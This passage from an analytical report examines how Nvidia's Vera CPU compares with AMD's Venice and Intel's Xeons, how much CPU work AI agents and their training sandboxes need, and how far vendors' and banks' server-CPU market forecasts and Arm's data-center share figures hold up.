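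Going by the chips' power ratings, Vera would be about 25% more efficient than AMD's EPYC 9755 on Nvidia's SPEC test, where the two did almost the same amount of work. It would be about 90% more efficient than Intel's Xeon if it is 55% faster, as in the Phoronix average. So "twice as efficient" is plausible against Intel's chip on work that suits Vera, but much too high against AMD's when every core is busy. These estimates are uncertain because actual power use can differ a lot from the ratings.

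### Venice changes the comparison

AMD launched Venice in July 2026, two days after Nvidia published its white paper. Nvidia's partners were due to start selling Vera servers in the second half of the year, so many buyers will compare Vera with Venice rather than Turin.

AMD's Venice chips, sold as the EPYC 9006 series, have 8 to 256 cores and run at up to 5 gigahertz, according to HotHardware's *AMD Ships Helios AI Rack With EPYC 9006 CPUs* (2026). The largest, the EPYC 9996, runs 512 threads. At least one version uses LPDDR5X memory, as Vera does. NAND Research (2026) describes Venice as the first x86 server chip in volume production on TSMC's 2-nanometer process. Vera uses an older 3-nanometer process, which fits fewer transistors into the same area.

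Venice still consists of several dies, but AMD has reduced the disadvantages of splitting the chip. Wong and Patel describe eight dies of 32 cores each in the largest version, with faster links to the central hub. The cores on each die share 128 megabytes of cache (fast on-chip memory), and a program can use up to 32 cores before it has to cross to another die. For AI host CPUs, AMD uses smaller dies with faster cores, up to 96 cores in total.

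AMD first compared Venice with Vera in June, using a model of a 100-kilowatt rack. AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) estimates that a rack of the largest Turin chips would do 2.37 times as much work as a rack of Veras, and a rack of Venices 3.30 times as much. But AMD had not tested Vera. It multiplied its old results for Grace by 1.63, the average improvement Phoronix found. That average came from a different set of programs, and AMD applied it to web servers, databases and other software that can use every core. HotHardware's *AMD Claims 256-Core Zen 6 EPYC CPU Smokes NVIDIA Vera* notes that the figures for both Vera and Venice rest entirely on AMD's models.

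AMD had better data in July, when it could run the same SPEC test on Venice with the same compiler Nvidia had used. Tom's Hardware's *AMD exec was 'very happy' to see Nvidia's Vera performance results* gives the scores. The table's power figures include the processors but not their memory.

| Two-chip server | Cores per chip | Rated watts per chip | SPEC score | Score per core | Score per rated watt |
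| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vera (Nvidia's test) | 88 | 450 | 925 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| EPYC 9755, Turin (Nvidia's test) | 128 | 500 | 898 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Venice, 96 cores (AMD's test) | 96 | 600 | 1,210 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| EPYC 9996, Venice (AMD's test) | 256 | 600 | 2,070 | 4.0 | 1.7 |

AMD's claims of 2.2 times Vera's throughput and 1.2 times its speed per core come from two different chips. The throughput figure is for a 256-core chip whose cores are slower than Vera's. The per-core figure is for a 96-core chip that uses more power than Vera and is probably less efficient once memory is included. Tom's Hardware also could not match this 600-watt chip to a product, since the closest one in AMD's range is rated at 500 watts.

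The July scores also suggest that AMD's June model overstated Venice's advantage. In the model, a Venice rack did 2.4 times as much work as a Vera rack on an older version of SPEC, which implies 3.4 times as much per server. In AMD's own test on the newer version, a Venice server did only 2.2 times as much work as a Vera server. Using that ratio in the June model reduces Venice's advantage per rack to about 1.6 times.

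AMD's Venice still has a clear lead in total throughput, and AMD can probably match or beat Vera's speed per core. But these results come from the companies' own tests, which cover only the integer work typical of compilers and databases. They don't show how the chips compare on scientific calculations with decimals.

### Which rack does more work?

Nvidia also advertised its standalone, liquid-cooled Vera rack as having four times the density of traditional x86 racks. The rack holds 256 CPUs, with a total of 22,528 cores and 45,056 threads. Nvidia says it can run 22,500 separate environments at once, or about one per core. If "density" means CPUs per rack, Nvidia was comparing it with a rack of 64 CPUs, such as 32 ordinary two-chip servers.

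AMD's competing rack, Helion, holds up to 144 Venice CPUs. That is far fewer than Nvidia's rack holds, but together they have nearly 74,000 threads. The table compares the two racks, assuming that every Helion chip is a 600-watt EPYC 9996 with the fastest memory and that all the chips perform as well as they did in the two-chip servers.

| | Vera rack | Helion rack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CPUs | 256 | 144 |
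| Cores | 22,528 | 36,864 |
| Threads | 45,056 | 73,728 |
| Rated CPU power | 115 kilowatts | 86 kilowatts |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 307 terabytes per second | 230 terabytes per second |
| Combined SPEC score | 118,000 | 149,000 |

Helion has 64% more threads than the Vera rack, but its combined score is only 26% higher because each Vera thread does about 30% more work in this test. The number of CPUs is an even worse guide to the score, since the Vera rack has 78% more CPUs but scores lower.

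Vera might still win on programs that move a lot of data, such as those that analyze large databases, because its rack has a third more memory bandwidth. It might also be better for agents that need quick answers, if there are enough cores for all of them.

Power limits would help Helion. A data center that can supply only 100 kilowatts to a rack could not run 256 Veras at their full rating. It would have to install fewer or run them somewhat slower at reduced power, which Nvidia allows down to 250 watts each. Memory, networking and cooling equipment would use part of the supply in either rack. A buyer would learn more by running its own agents on both racks under the same power limit than by comparing thread counts.

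### Intel's Xeons

Intel has less to offer against Vera than AMD does. Its fastest cores in mid-2026 were still those of Granite Rapids, part of the Xeon 6 family from 2024. Its new chip for 2026, Clearwater Forest (sold as Xeon 6+), takes the opposite approach to Vera, with up to 288 small, power-saving cores. Intel makes these cores with its newest manufacturing process, 18A, and stacks them on dies that hold cache and memory circuits.

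Stacking the dies proved difficult, and Intel delayed the chip from late 2025 to the first half of 2026. Wong and Patel report that Intel projected it to be only 17% faster than the previous small-core Xeon at the same core count. They note that the connections between the cores and the cache below them are fairly slow, perhaps because of the stacking problems. ServeTheHome finds that the chip does well on total throughput and can beat Vera on that measure, but seems unable to beat the 192-core Turin that AMD launched in 2024. The Intel chip's individual cores are much slower than Vera's.

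Diamond Rapids, the next Xeon with large cores, should compete with Vera more directly. In July, Shrout expected it to arrive "within the year". Wong and Patel describe a design much like AMD's, with four dies of cores around two central hubs, 16 memory channels and up to 192 cores in the main versions. Intel removed multithreading, so each core runs only one thread. This avoids the interference between threads that Nvidia's spatial multithreading is meant to reduce, but loses the roughly 30% extra output that a second thread provides on Granite Rapids.

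Wong and Patel expected Diamond Rapids to be about 40% faster than Granite Rapids. Since it has 50% more cores, each core would do about 7% less work than a Granite Rapids core with both threads busy. If they are right, Intel would remain well behind Vera in speed per core and behind Venice in total throughput.

Intel also canceled a cheaper version of Diamond Rapids with eight memory channels. According to Wong and Patel, this leaves Intel's highest-volume group of server customers without a new generation until at least 2028. Nvidia's single 88-core chip is a poor substitute for a range of smaller Xeons, but AMD is preparing an eight-channel Venice with up to 128 cores. In that part of the market, AMD is probably a bigger threat to Intel than Nvidia is.

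## Why do AI agents need more CPUs, and how large could the market become?

Nvidia and AMD both expect AI agents to multiply sales of server CPUs. Agents rely on CPUs far more than chatbots do, and several research groups have measured the difference. But those measurements alone don't show that the market will reach $200 billion, because an agent's CPU is idle most of the time and operators can share it among many agents.

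### What happens during one task

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug. A program called a harness, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, assembles a prompt from the request, a list of available tools and everything that has happened so far. The harness runs on a CPU, as does the tokenizer, which turns the text into the numbers a model works with. A GPU then runs the model, which might write a command to search the code for a function. The harness passes this command to a sandbox, where a CPU runs it. The harness then adds the result to the prompt, and the GPU runs the model again.

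The cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,641 tasks run on ten agent applications. The average task involved 14 model calls and 25 tool calls. Coding tasks often took more than ten minutes. Sandboxes typically peaked at about 0.8 gigabytes of memory, but some needed 28 gigabytes while compiling and testing code.

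On Nvidia's May earnings call, Bank of America's Vivek Arya asked whether agents' CPU work was new or taken from GPUs. Jensen Huang answered that the "thinking" stays on GPUs, while the harness and most tools run on CPUs. He expects there will eventually be billions of agents, each with the equivalent of its own PC.

### Practice in sandboxes

AI developers also need CPUs to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. For a coding exercise, the model gets a sandbox to work in and a code repository with a known problem. In the system *Sandman* (2026) describes, the trainer then copies the model's changes into a fresh sandbox and runs tests to score them. The model usually attempts each exercise several times so that the trainer can compare the results, and every attempt needs its own sandboxes.

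*VenusRL* (2026) puts this practice phase at more than 70% of training time. That figure includes the time the model spends running on GPUs, so the CPU share is smaller. In the production system it describes, sandboxes made up more than 60% of non-GPU costs.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published the most detailed figures. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit of about 160 CPU servers with 30,000 cores in total. The unit creates about 3 million sandboxes a day and has run about 380,000 at once. A single job can request 32,000 sandboxes.

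This comes to nearly 13 sandboxes per core. DeepSeek can fit that many because a sandbox is idle most of the time, waiting for the model. About 90% of the sandboxes used, on average, no more than 5% of their requested CPU capacity.

Nvidia assumes about one environment per core when it says a rack of Veras can run 22,500. At that density, DeepSeek would need 17 racks to run 380,000 sandboxes, but its 30,000 cores would fill fewer than two. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek's cores are not Veras and the company rents extra cloud machines at busy times. Still, it shows how much the demand for CPUs depends on how many sandboxes operators run on each core.

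### How much of the time do tools take?

How much CPU capacity AI agents need depends on the kind of agent and the hardware. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) tested five kinds of agent on two machines, one with a 64-core Intel Xeon and a workstation GPU, and the other with Nvidia's Grace and a faster H200 GPU. Two of its five authors work at Intel, which benefits if customers think CPUs matter more. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) timed three agent harnesses on a server with 96 CPU cores and one H100 GPU. Its authors include employees of AMD, Amazon and Microsoft, which all design server CPUs.

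The table also includes results from Chang and colleagues' ten applications, and from *AgentLens* (2026), *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) and *DynAMO* (2026).

| Study | What the agent did | Tools' share of total time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raj and colleagues | Document search | 81–89% |
| Raj and colleagues | Coding, slower GPU | 25–38% |
| Raj and colleagues | Coding, faster GPU | up to 65% |
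| Chang and colleagues | Operating a desktop computer | over 70% |
| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | Document search | 62% |
| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | Coding | 39% |
| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | Web search | 10.5% |
| Park and colleagues | Coding, terminal and research tasks | 13–48% |
| *AgentLens* | Various, across several frameworks | 22–43% |
| *DynAMO* | Industrial asset management | 9% |

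AMD's marketing article *Why Is Everyone Talking About CPUs and Agentic AI?* puts the CPU's share higher, at 50–90% of total run time. That fits document search and desktop agents, but most of the coding results are below 50%.

The highest CPU shares partly reflect how researchers set up their tests. Raj and colleagues had the CPU compare each question with a huge collection of documents by exact search, which is slow. They also used models of at most 32 billion parameters, which run quickly. A larger model would take longer on the same GPU and reduce the CPU's share. Time spent on tools isn't always CPU time. In one of Chang and colleagues' applications, which does machine learning research, experiments took 90% of the time, but they ran in sandboxes with GPUs.

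Faster GPUs raise the CPU's share of a task's running time. If a coding task takes 60 seconds on the GPU and 40 on the CPU, a GPU twice as fast cuts the total to 70 seconds and raises the CPU's share from 40% to 57%. Raj and colleagues saw a similar jump between their two machines, though the CPUs also differed, and Grace may have run the tools more slowly than the Xeon. I think the CPU's growing share is the best technical argument for spending more on CPUs, because a slow tool call can leave a much more expensive GPU idle.

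To find out what kind of CPU would help, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues recorded a coding agent's commands and replayed them on an Intel desktop chip at different settings (*CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, 2026). They subtracted the model's time, which left a median of about 11 seconds per task for the CPU part.

Giving one agent four cores instead of one sped up this part by only 3–5%. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz sped it up by 15%, or by 34% when eight agents ran at once. This supports Nvidia's view that a single agent gains more from a fast core than from extra cores, though the gain is small given that the clock speed more than doubled.

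### How much energy do the CPUs use?

Raj and colleagues also measured energy on the Grace machine, counting only what the chips used above their idle level. The CPU used 61% of that energy in document search. In coding, it used 10–16% when the machine handled a few tasks at once and 33% when it handled 128.

These figures are for one CPU paired with one GPU. The largest models run on many GPUs. *KAIROS* (2026), which studies power use in agent systems, finds that GPUs still draw the most power. At Microsoft's Fairwater site, the building for CPUs and storage draws about a sixth as much power as the GPU cluster it supports.

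### From one CPU per eight GPUs to one each?

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, described the long-standing norm as one CPU for every four to eight GPUs, according to the market research company TrendForce (2026). Particle News' *AMD lifts server CPU outlook as agentic AI fuels new demand* reports that AMD expects the ratio to move toward one to one, with more CPUs than GPUs in some places. TrendForce expects one CPU for every one or two GPUs. Bank of America expects the ratio to rise from one CPU per four GPUs for training, to one per two when models answer users, to about one per GPU for agents.

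The ratio of CPUs to GPUs is also a poor measure of computing power, because server CPUs vary so much in their number of cores. When four GPUs share one 64-core CPU, there are 16 CPU cores per GPU. Replacing that CPU with a 256-core Venice raises this to 64, but the ratio is still one to four. UBS, an investment bank, expects agents to need three to five times as many CPU cores per GPU, and bigger chips could supply much of that without changing the ratio.

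Park and colleagues kept 32 agents active on one H100. At that ratio, an 88-core Vera could serve the agents of roughly three GPUs if each agent had its own core, as in Nvidia's rack, or about 35 GPUs if operators packed in sandboxes as densely as DeepSeek does. One Vera per GPU would make sense only if each agent kept almost three cores busy all the time.

The model in that test was fairly small. Larger models usually need several GPUs to serve the same number of agents, which lowers the number of CPUs needed per GPU, but newer GPUs can each serve more agents, which raises it. The calculation also leaves out host CPUs, of which Nvidia already installs one for every two Rubin GPUs. Even so, the measurements are hard to reconcile with parity unless operators share their CPUs badly or give each agent far more to do.

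AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* argues that agents need whole new racks of CPU servers beside the GPU systems, not just a few more host CPUs, and that the CPU-to-GPU ratio is therefore the wrong measure. AMD has a commercial reason to prefer this view, since customers can fill a separate rack with EPYC chips even if all their GPUs come from Nvidia.

### The forecasts

AMD's forecast for the server CPU market in 2030 nearly quadrupled in nine months. In November 2025, AMD expected the market to grow by 18% a year to about $60 billion. In May 2026, Su raised the forecast to more than 35% a year and over $120 billion. By August, AMD expected about $220 billion, according to Wang (2026) in *AMD says server CPU market to hit US$220B by 2030*.

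Banks and research companies also expect rapid growth. 陳's Chinese-language article *AI智能體浪潮引爆「超級周期」* gives Citi's forecast, and 凤凰网's *代理AI时代，CPU要和GPU“1:1”？* (2026) gives Bank of America's latest. Particle News, which summarizes other outlets' reporting, gives UBS's forecast, and Mint's *In rush to buy CPUs, Intel won’t be the only winner* gives Arm's. DIGITIMES's *Agentic AI 浪潮來襲* (2026) is the most recent of these articles.

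| Forecaster | When | Server CPU market in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMD | November 2025 | about $60 billion |
| Bank of America | before its 2026 increases | $60 billion, from $27 billion in 2025 |
| Arm | by May 2026 | $100 billion |
| AMD | May 2026 | over $120 billion |
| Citi | spring 2026 | $132 billion, from $29.3 billion in 2025 |
| UBS | spring 2026 | $170 billion |
| Nvidia | May 2026 | $200 billion, but with no target year |
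| AMD | July and August 2026 | about $220 billion |
| Bank of America | August 2026 | over $210 billion, raised from about $170 billion |
| DIGITIMES | November 2026 | $175.8 billion |

Nvidia's figure doesn't really belong in the same list, because it has no target year or stated method and probably leaves out host CPUs.

AMD, Nvidia and Arm all sell into the market they are forecasting, and a high forecast helps them attract investors and persuade customers to order early. The banks don't sell chips, but they aren't fully independent of these companies. Bank of America's report compares racks of EPYC chips with racks of Veras and gives the same results as AMD's June model, although AMD had not tested a Vera.

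Citi and Bank of America both break down their totals, which makes it possible to see where they disagree.

| 2030 market | Citi | Bank of America |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose servers | $51 billion | about $30 billion |
| Host CPUs in AI systems | $21 billion | about $90 billion |
| Standalone CPUs for agents | $59 billion | about $90 billion |
| Total | $132 billion | over $210 billion |

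Most of the gap comes from host CPUs, where Bank of America's figure is more than four times Citi's. Citi's figure looks too low unless it leaves out the CPUs that Nvidia builds into its own systems. Those CPUs alone may bring Nvidia about $15 billion in fiscal 2027.

The figures for agents are closer together, but both are guesses about a business that barely existed in 2025. Citi expects it to grow by 185% a year, which implies sales of about $0.3 billion in 2025. From such a small base, a slightly different growth rate changes the forecast a lot. At 150% a year, sales would reach about $30 billion in 2030, half of Citi's figure.

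### What could make the market smaller?

AI companies could run agents more efficiently. Much of the current waste comes from reserving a sandbox's resources while it waits, and DeepSeek has shown how much an operator can save by sharing those resources. Software can also avoid repeating work. Chang and colleagues found that 67% of searches in one commercial search application were repeated queries, so the application could often have reused an earlier answer. Raj and colleagues raised the throughput of one busy agent system by 1.7 times just by limiting how many tasks used the CPU at once.

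There is a limit to how many sandboxes can share a server. At DeepSeek, urgent tasks took 45% longer when other sandboxes used the same cores, and still took 17% longer with careful scheduling. Memory can also run out before the cores are busy. *VenusRL* calls memory the main limit on how many sandboxes fit on a server, so some operators may need more memory rather than more CPUs. And if agents become cheaper to run, people will probably use more of them, which would offset some of the savings.

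Some of the work could move to GPUs. Huang said on the May call that Nvidia was working with Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens and Adobe to run their software on GPUs, because agents need faster responses than people do. Nvidia earns money either way, but Intel would lose business.

Research so far suggests that agents' work will move from CPUs to GPUs gradually. *Agentic CPU-GPU Scheduling for Heterogeneous AI Workloads* (2026) tested four tools that each ran faster on a GPU when run alone. When all four shared one GPU, each took 43–250% longer, so moving one of them back to the CPU could make sense. *Ready Cohorts* (2026) looked at moving an agent's control logic to a GPU and did not find enough savings on CPUs to pay for a GPU dedicated to the job.

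The CPU forecasts depend more on growth in AI spending than on CPUs gaining share. Bank of America expects CPUs to make up about 10% of a $2.2 trillion market for data center systems in 2030, up from less than 7% in 2024 and 2025. If their share stayed at 7%, CPU sales would still reach about $150 billion. The larger share therefore adds only about $60 billion to the forecast, and the rest depends on the expected boom in total spending. If total spending were half what the bank expects, CPU sales would be about $110 billion even at a 10% share.

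The forecasts must also assume that customers will pay much more per chip. At 2025's average price of about $1,200, a $220 billion market would mean selling more than 180 million server CPUs a year, about nine times the number of EPYC and Xeon SP chips that Intel and AMD shipped in 2025. At the $5,000 that analysts estimate for a Vera, it would mean selling 44 million. Larger chips justify higher prices, but some of the recent increases come from the shortage. Citi's forecast came out after Intel and AMD had raised some prices, which could fall once supply catches up.

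### How much share could Intel and AMD lose?

If the market grows as these forecasts suggest, Intel and AMD can lose a lot of market share without losing sales. The table shows the share of the 2030 market that x86 suppliers would need to match their 2025 revenue. It uses both Tom's Hardware's $30 billion figure for 2025 and a $25 billion figure that fits the other evidence better.

| Market in 2030 | Share needed to keep $30 billion | Share needed to keep $25 billion |
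| --- | --- | --- |
| $60 billion | 50% | 42% |
| $120 billion | 25% | 21% |
| $200 billion | 15% | 12.5% |

Bank of America forecasts that Intel's share of server CPU revenue will fall from about 34% in 2026 to 22% in 2030, while its sales grow by about 22% a year. In a $210 billion market, that share would give Intel sales of about $46 billion in 2030, up from about $21 billion in 2026.

Bank of America expects AMD to have about 31% of the market in 2030, or $65 billion, which would bring Intel and AMD's combined sales to about $111 billion. Citi expects Intel to have 47% and AMD 34%. If those are shares of revenue, they come to about $107 billion, so the two banks expect nearly the same x86 sales even though their market totals differ by almost $80 billion. Bank of America's total is higher, and it expects nearly all of the extra money to go to Arm chips, including Vera.

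In a $200 billion market, x86 suppliers with a 15% share would match their 2025 revenue but miss out on all the growth, much of which they could have captured.

Nvidia's forecasts imply that its CPU revenue will pass $40 billion in fiscal 2028. If it does, the whole market would have to reach at least $65 billion to $70 billion by around the end of 2027 for x86 sales to stay at their 2025 level, even without counting the chips that cloud companies design for themselves. In November 2025, AMD forecast a smaller market than that for 2030.

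## How far have data centers moved from x86 to Arm?

Most server CPUs that data centers bought in 2026 still used the x86 instruction set. Arm probably had 13% to 18% of the chips shipped in the first half of the year, and its share was rising. Some published figures are far higher, at 45%, 50% or even 90%, but they are based either on the price of whole servers or on only certain buyers.

Much of the shift happened before Vera. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had been replacing x86 chips with their own Arm CPUs, and Nvidia's Grace had become the host CPU in many AI systems. Companies that buy their software from other firms have moved much less.

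### Arm's share of the chips

Mercury Research estimated that Arm chips made up 13.2% of server CPUs in the first quarter of 2026, according to Techzine's *AMD gains ground in servers thanks to AI boom* (2026). Their share reached a record 13.6% in the second quarter, according to Cnews.cz's *Intel dál ztrácí tržní podíl ve prospěch AMD* (2026).

Mercury warns that its Arm figures may be less accurate than its x86 ones because Arm sales data are harder to get. Intel and AMD publish their revenue, but Amazon makes Graviton only for its own data centers, so outsiders have to infer how many it uses.

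UBS put Arm's share higher than Mercury did, at 17.7% of units in the first quarter, up from 11.5% a year earlier, according to *AMD Server CPU Revenue Share Hits Record 46.2% as Intel Faces Pressure* (Munene, 2026). UBS's figures for Intel and AMD, given in Parameter (2026), are in almost exactly the same ratio as Mercury's. The two firms must therefore disagree about the number of Arm chips, of which UBS counts about 40% more.

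Mercury put Arm's share at 13.2% in both early 2025 and early 2026, but those figures can't both be right given its own shipment data. It found that Arm server shipments nearly doubled over that year while x86 shipments grew by a little over 10%, so a 13.2% share in early 2026 implies only about 8% a year earlier. Mercury may have revised its older estimate, or press reports may have mixed different measures. UBS's two figures fit the growth rates, so they are probably a better guide to the trend, though not necessarily to Arm's share at any given time.

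Mercury's x86 total also includes Intel's cheap networking and storage chips, which makes Arm's share look smaller. Counting only EPYC and Xeon SP on the x86 side would raise Arm's share from 13.6% to about 17.5%.

Arm's share probably rose again at the end of 2026. The research company DIGITIMES expected the big American cloud companies to buy 13% more servers in the fourth quarter than in the third, mainly because new Arm machines were arriving, according to 聯合新聞網's *研調：2026年第3季全球伺服器出貨季減0.8%* (2026). The big server brands expected shortages of x86 CPUs and memory to limit their sales, and DIGITIMES forecast that combined shipments from Dell, Supermicro and HPE would fall 6.5%.

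Most of that growth came from chips other than Vera. DIGITIMES expected machines with Nvidia's older Grace CPU to raise Meta's share of all servers shipped from 13.4% to 19%. It also expected Google to start receiving large numbers of AI servers with Google's own Arm CPU. Lee and Li (2026) reported in *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth* that Vera Rubin faced supply constraints.

### Where the 45% comes from

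*Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue* (Shilov, 2026), published in June 2026, reported an Arm share about three times as high as Mercury's. The figure comes from the market research company IDC, which measures revenue from complete servers, including their GPUs and memory. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion in the First Quarter* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) puts servers without x86 CPUs at 47.9% of server revenue that quarter.

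Server revenue is a poor measure of CPU sales because GPU servers cost so much. In the second quarter they sold for about $170,000 on average, compared with $13,000 for a server without AI chips (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*). Suppose a buyer chooses a $170,000 GPU server with two Arm host CPUs, together worth $10,000, instead of a similar server with x86 hosts. Intel or AMD loses at most a $10,000 sale, but IDC's total for Arm server revenue grows by the full $170,000.

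IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) splits revenue from servers with GPUs or other AI chips by CPU type. Subtracting those figures from the total for all servers gives a rough estimate of revenue from ordinary servers. The estimate is rough because the figures come from two IDC surveys whose totals for AI servers differ by about $1 billion.

| First quarter of 2026 | Non-x86 servers | x86 servers | Non-x86 share |
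| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All servers | $58.7 billion | $63.9 billion | 48% |
| Servers with GPUs or other AI chips | $53.0 billion | $34.6 billion | 61% |
| Ordinary servers | $5.7 billion | $29.3 billion | 16% |

About 90% of the non-x86 revenue came from AI servers. Among ordinary servers, the non-x86 share was about 16%, and some of that belongs to IBM, whose mainframes use neither x86 nor Arm. So once AI servers and their GPUs are excluded, IDC's data roughly agree with the unit shares from Mercury and UBS.

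IDC's revenue figures show that AI servers with Arm host CPUs overtook those with x86 within two quarters. Revenue from x86 AI servers fell from $51.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $34.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while revenue from Arm AI servers rose from $29.8 billion to $53.0 billion. IDC attributes this to large buyers choosing Nvidia's NVL72 racks, which use Nvidia's Arm-based Grace CPU, over their own x86 designs.

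The shift partly reversed in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue from x86 servers grew 44% from the previous quarter and non-x86 revenue grew 27%, so the non-x86 share fell to 44.8%. Stolarski and colleagues still describe non-x86 servers as closing in on x86, which is true compared with a year earlier but not with the previous quarter.

### Where the 90% comes from

Counterpoint Research's *Arm-based CPUs to Capture 90% of AI ASIC Server CPU Market* (2026) covers a much narrower market. AI ASICs are chips designed specifically for AI work, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, and like GPUs they need a host CPU. Counterpoint expects Arm-based CPUs to make up at least 90% of those hosts by 2029, up from around 25% in 2025. The forecast excludes standalone CPUs and the hosts in Nvidia's and AMD's GPU systems. Tom's Hardware's *Report claims Arm chips will power 90 percent of AI servers*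 points out that many AI servers will keep using ordinary EPYC and Xeon chips.

In the May 2026 UBS report *Exploring the Impact of Agentic AI on the CPU Market*, Arcuri, Winkler and colleagues estimated how many host CPUs each kind of AI system uses. The second row appears to cover mostly x86 chips in servers with Nvidia GPUs. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts.

| Host CPUs, in millions | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
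| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia GPUs with Nvidia's own CPU | 0.12 | 1.49 | 3.66 | 5.13 |
| Nvidia GPUs with another company's CPU | 1.15 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| AMD GPUs | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Google's TPUs | 0.16 | 0.37 | 1.31 | 3.15 |
| Amazon's Trainium | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

Google's and Amazon's AI chips needed fewer than half a million host CPUs in 2025, when the whole market was around 30 million server CPUs. This part of the market is growing so fast that x86 sales in it may not fall even if x86's share does. If x86 had 75% of these hosts in 2025, it sold about 350,000 CPUs. In 2027 Google and Amazon should need about 3.9 million, and even a 10% share would be 390,000, so Intel and AMD would keep roughly the sales they had while missing nearly all of the growth.

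UBS estimates that the number of other companies' host CPUs in servers with Nvidia GPUs fell by 40% between 2024 and 2025, while Nvidia's own rose from almost nothing to 1.5 million.

### The cloud companies' own CPUs

Hyperscalers design their own CPUs mainly to save money and power. A company that designs its own chips doesn't pay Intel's or AMD's profit. The design is expensive but is paid for only once, so it makes sense for a company that will use hundreds of thousands of chips. Power matters because it often limits how much computing fits in a data center. Counterpoint Research says Arm CPUs deliver up to twice the performance per watt of comparable x86 racks, though the experts UBS interviewed suggested an advantage of about 30%.

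A cloud company that designs its own chip can also leave out features its customers don't need, match the CPU to its own AI chips, and depend less on Intel's schedule, which had slipped repeatedly.

Amazon has gone furthest. According to Arm, Amazon's Arm-based Graviton chips have supplied more than half of the new CPU capacity in its cloud for three years in a row. That share covers only new capacity, and Amazon still runs x86 servers from earlier years. Graviton also serves as the host for Amazon's Trainium3 chips. Business Weekly's *Arm nears bold compute forecast as hyperscalers flourish* reports that 98% of the thousand largest customers of EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual computers, use Graviton in production, but that figure would include a customer with one small program on Graviton and thousands on x86.

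Google started later, but some of its largest services, including Gmail and YouTube, now run on Arm as well as x86. Counterpoint considers Google's use of its Axion CPU in TPU systems the most important single step in the move to Arm hosts. Microsoft's Cobalt is harder to assess. Arm reported in late 2025 that Microsoft offered Cobalt 100 in 29 cloud regions, but that doesn't show how many customers rent it. Microsoft has also paired Cobalt with its Maia AI chips from the start.

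In 2025, Arm expected to supply nearly half of the CPUs that the top hyperscalers deployed that year, and in June 2026 it said its share of the hyperscale cloud market had passed 50% (Wang, 2026, *Arm says it tops 50% share in hyperscale cloud*).

If this means that half of the chips are Arm, it is hard to reconcile with Mercury's and UBS's figures. Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Center CPU Dominance Is Shifting To AMD And Arm* (2025) estimates that the top four hyperscalers buy about half of all x86 server chips, or roughly 11 million a year at the rate of late 2024. If they installed as many Arm chips as x86 chips, Arm's share of the whole market would be about a third, nearly twice UBS's figure.

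Arm probably means computing capacity, since one of its executives, Mohamed Awad, spoke in 2025 of half the "compute" shipped to the top hyperscalers. Amazon's newest chip, Graviton5, has 192 cores, as many as three 64-core Xeons, so Arm chips could supply half of a cloud company's cores while making up far less than half of its chips.

UBS's market-share figures imply that companies installed around 4.3 million Arm server CPUs in 2025. Subtracting Nvidia's 1.5 million leaves 2.8 million, most of which cloud companies probably made for themselves. If each replaced one x86 chip at the average price of about $1,200, Intel and AMD missed roughly $3.4 billion of sales that year, before Nvidia sold its first Vera. Mercury's lower Arm count would reduce the estimate to about $2 billion. But a Graviton5 can do the work of several average Xeons, so the true loss could be higher than either figure.

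### More Arm suppliers

Arm had always licensed its designs to other companies, but in 2026 it began selling its own server chip. It announced the chip, the Arm AGI CPU, on March 24, with Meta as the first customer. Counterpoint Research expects it to compete mainly with x86 and to serve as a host for custom AI chips (*Arm AGI CPU targets demand for heterogeneous archetectures in data centers*, 2026). Meta plans to use it with its own MTIA AI chips. By November Arm expected up to $2 billion in sales from its own chips, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体設計のアームはライセンス収入5割増* (2026). That is far less than Nvidia's $20 billion, but the chip gives companies without their own CPU another way to leave x86.

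Qualcomm gave up on server CPUs in the late 2010s but is trying again. Digital Citizen's *AI Server CPU Market Could Surpass $210 Billion by 2030* lists it with Nvidia and Arm among the companies pushing into the market.

### What it takes to move a program

Recompiling a program for Arm is often easier than getting Arm versions of its libraries, the collections of code that other people wrote for jobs like encryption or video compression. Most common compilers can produce Arm code, and programs in languages such as Python or Java mostly need an Arm version of the software that runs them. But almost every program also depends on libraries, and a single one without an Arm version can keep the whole program on x86. Some of the fastest libraries contain instructions written by hand for x86, so someone has to write an Arm equivalent or accept slower code.

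The engineers then have to check that the program gives the right answers under heavy load, when mistakes in how cores share memory tend to appear. They also have to measure its speed, because code tuned for years on x86 may at first run slowly on Arm. A company without automated tests has to do much of this by hand for each program.

Licenses can also complicate moving purchased software to Arm. A customer usually can't recompile a vendor's program, and the vendor may not help if an unsupported version breaks. Some vendors also charge by the core, so moving a program from a 64-core EPYC to an 88-core Vera could cost more, even if each Vera core is a little faster.

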